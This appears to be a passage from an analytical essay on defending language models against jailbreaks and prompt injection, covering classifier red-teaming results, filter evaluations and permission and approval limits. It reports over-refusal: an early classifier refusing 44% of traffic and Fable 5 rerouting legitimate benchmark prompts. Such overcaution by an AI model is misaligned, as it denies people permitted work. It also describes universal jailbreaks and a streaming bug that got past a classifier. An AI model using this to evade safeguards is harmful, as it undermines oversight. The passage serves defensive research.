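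Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a subject. Their reasoning is that making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without training needs reliable help with most of them. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, roughly what the best tester in their study achieved. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is

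$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006,$$

or 0.6%. An attacker who needs only one answer still has a 60% chance. A guardrail that stops universal jailbreaks may therefore give little protection where one answer is enough. The calculation is also too optimistic if the attacker can retry a failed step with a different jailbreak.

### What human testers found

Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack an early version, a practice known as red-teaming. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But that version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it far too strict for real use. The better-known figure, a 0.38% increase in refusals, comes from a different version that had faced only automated attacks at that point.

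In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by classifiers for a week. Four participants got it to answer all eight test questions, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged during the test, though in real use it could have updated them. An automatic grader also told participants when an answer was good enough, which is feedback a real attacker wouldn't have.

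The successor, which Cunningham and colleagues presented in January 2026, is an exchange classifier with a cheap first stage. That stage is a probe, which passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the probe with the larger classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% additional computation, down from 23.7% for the 2025 system.

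Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs. They counted a vulnerability as serious if exploiting it produced answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
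| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Whole-exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings in computing power are large and hard to dispute. The 0.05% refusal rate is also impressive, and it reflects real requests because it comes from a month of silent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but that earlier figure is based on only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third.

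The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. If the final system were no better than the two-stage cascade, they would still have had about a 50% chance of finding at most one serious vulnerability. Even at the oldest design's vulnerability rate, the chance would have been about 12%. The result therefore shows that the final system is hard to break, but not that it is harder to break than the cascade.

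In the paid tests of the cascade, no jailbreak got answers to every question in the detail an unguarded model would give. This doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The paper reports no such success against the final system, but a well-funded group could spend far more than 1,700 hours trying.

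A guardrail can still be useful even if determined experts can break it, because working around it can make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and 32% with the other. An attacker without scientific training might not know which answers were wrong. But the difference between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests a better one could preserve more of the model's ability.

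The later Fable 5 bypass of Anthropic's classifiers concerned cybersecurity, so it doesn't show whether the January system still works for weapons. Cybersecurity may be harder to guard, because finding a flaw to fix looks much like finding one to exploit.

### Old attacks against complete systems

Many jailbreak studies attack a model with no guardrail, which makes the attacks look more effective than they would be against a real application. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, ACL 2026) tested ten published attack methods against seven models and six filters. Five of the filters checked both the prompt and the answer, and the sixth checked only the prompt. At least one filter detected nearly every kind of attack.

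That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because one of the six filters, Meta's original Prompt Guard, flagged all 417 harmless prompts in a separate test on ordinary requests. A filter that blocks everything catches every attack, so the "at least one filter" standard is very easy to meet. Prompt Guard's threshold was probably part of the problem, since Piet and colleagues got much better results with one that allowed 1% false positives.

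In attacks on GPT-4o, Llama Guard let through between 3% and 48% of prompts, depending on the method. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as the filter, let through at most 4%. Some of the prompts that got through wouldn't have produced a harmful answer anyway. But o3 also flagged 14% of the harmless prompts, which were deliberately close to harmful subjects. Each check took about seven seconds and cost about one cent, or roughly \$960 a day for an application with 100,000 prompts a day.

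Xin, Chen and colleagues note that most of these attacks were not designed to get past filters. Their results support keeping even an imperfect guardrail, because it stops people who reuse published methods. The results provide much less evidence about how well it would stop an attacker who can test against it and try again.

### Limiting what an attack can do

Adaptive attackers have defeated current guardrails, including some of the strongest. Guardrails can also fail for reasons that no training would fix. In the 2025 tests, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software bug that let the system keep sending text for a while after the classifier had flagged it. People who hold the third view therefore think a developer should assume that some attacks will succeed and decide in advance what those attacks can reach.

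Limited permissions work best against prompt injections. An attacker can steal data through a prompt injection only if the AI agent reads text from outsiders, has access to private information and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, however old the guardrail is. But it also limits what the agent can do. An email assistant that can't send messages leaves its user to copy and paste every reply, and a travel assistant that can't spend money can't book a flight. A partial limit is often better. If an assistant can pay only familiar recipients, up to \$50 a day, most routine purchases still go through and an attacker gains very little.

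Human approval keeps the agent's abilities but makes a person confirm each risky action. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each check takes ten seconds, approving all of them would take 33 minutes a day, and most people would soon click "yes" without reading. If only five actions involve money or messages to outsiders, and only those need approval, the checks take less than a minute. The confirmation screen should get the recipient and amount directly from the application's code, since an agent that has followed a hidden instruction might describe the action misleadingly.

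Account bans make it harder to search for a weakness. Cunningham and colleagues counted 198,000 attempts on the final system by testers who each had more than 5% of their queries refused, so those attempts must have triggered at least 9,900 refusals. If Anthropic had closed each account after 20 refusals, the testers would have needed about 500 accounts in total to make the same number of attempts. A lucky attacker would need fewer, and an attacker who can download the guardrail can practise on a private copy with no risk of a ban.

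Bans can also affect honest users, because false positives are not spread evenly. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 ordinary prompts a month would be refused about once every two months. A chemist could be refused 20 times in a week. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased wrong refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions. Staff should therefore review accounts with repeated refusals instead of banning them automatically.

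Limiting permissions does little when the harm lies in the answer itself. A chatbot can explain how to make a weapon without being able to send email or spend money. In such cases, the developer can only limit who may ask or which model answers. Anthropic does both to some extent. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. In a post on the model's biology safeguards, Anthropic says it wants to widen access for researchers, partly through trusted access programmes. It explains that good and bad uses can look alike, since developing a treatment sometimes requires making the compound that causes the disease. Checking who is asking helps tell these uses apart, but it will probably exclude some capable people who have no institution to vouch for them.

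Sending requests to a weaker model also has a drawback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, it sent every prompt to Opus 4.8. Users who pay for the stronger model may have the same problem with legitimate work.

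### Where the positions meet, and what would divide them

The three approaches are compatible, and their supporters often say so. Sharma and colleagues recommend adding rapid response and monitoring to their classifiers, and editing a constitution is one way to update a guardrail. Broad training leaves fewer attacks to repair, while limited permissions reduce the damage before a repair is ready. Supporters disagree about which approach to prioritize, because each uses up staff time, money or users' patience.

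Fast updating is probably enough for a chatbot whose worst likely output is an offensive poem. For an email or shopping agent, limiting its permissions is the best first step, because the limits work even against attacks that nobody has noticed. A model that could help with weapons needs the broadest training available and control over who can use it.

Better evidence could change these priorities. Researchers could compare the value of broad training with that of fast updating by freezing a broadly trained guardrail for a year while updating a second copy, then paying equally skilled people to attack both. If the frozen copy took as many hours to break as the updated one, frequent updates would be adding little. The existing tests don't allow this comparison because Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between them.

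Companies' incident records could show whether attacks meet Peng and colleagues' condition, provided they show how much of the total harm happened before anyone noticed the attack. A faster response could have prevented harm from later uses of the attack, but even a one-hour update would have been too slow if the first few uses did most of the damage.

Human approval needs to be tested in a trial with real users. A company could randomly assign some users an agent that asks for approval before risky actions, plant harmless test injections, and count how many injections succeed and how many tasks users abandon. If approval stopped nearly all the injections and users abandoned only 1% more tasks, it would be hard to justify relying on a guardrail alone. If users abandoned a quarter of their tasks, many developers would switch approval off, and the guardrail would again be the main defence.
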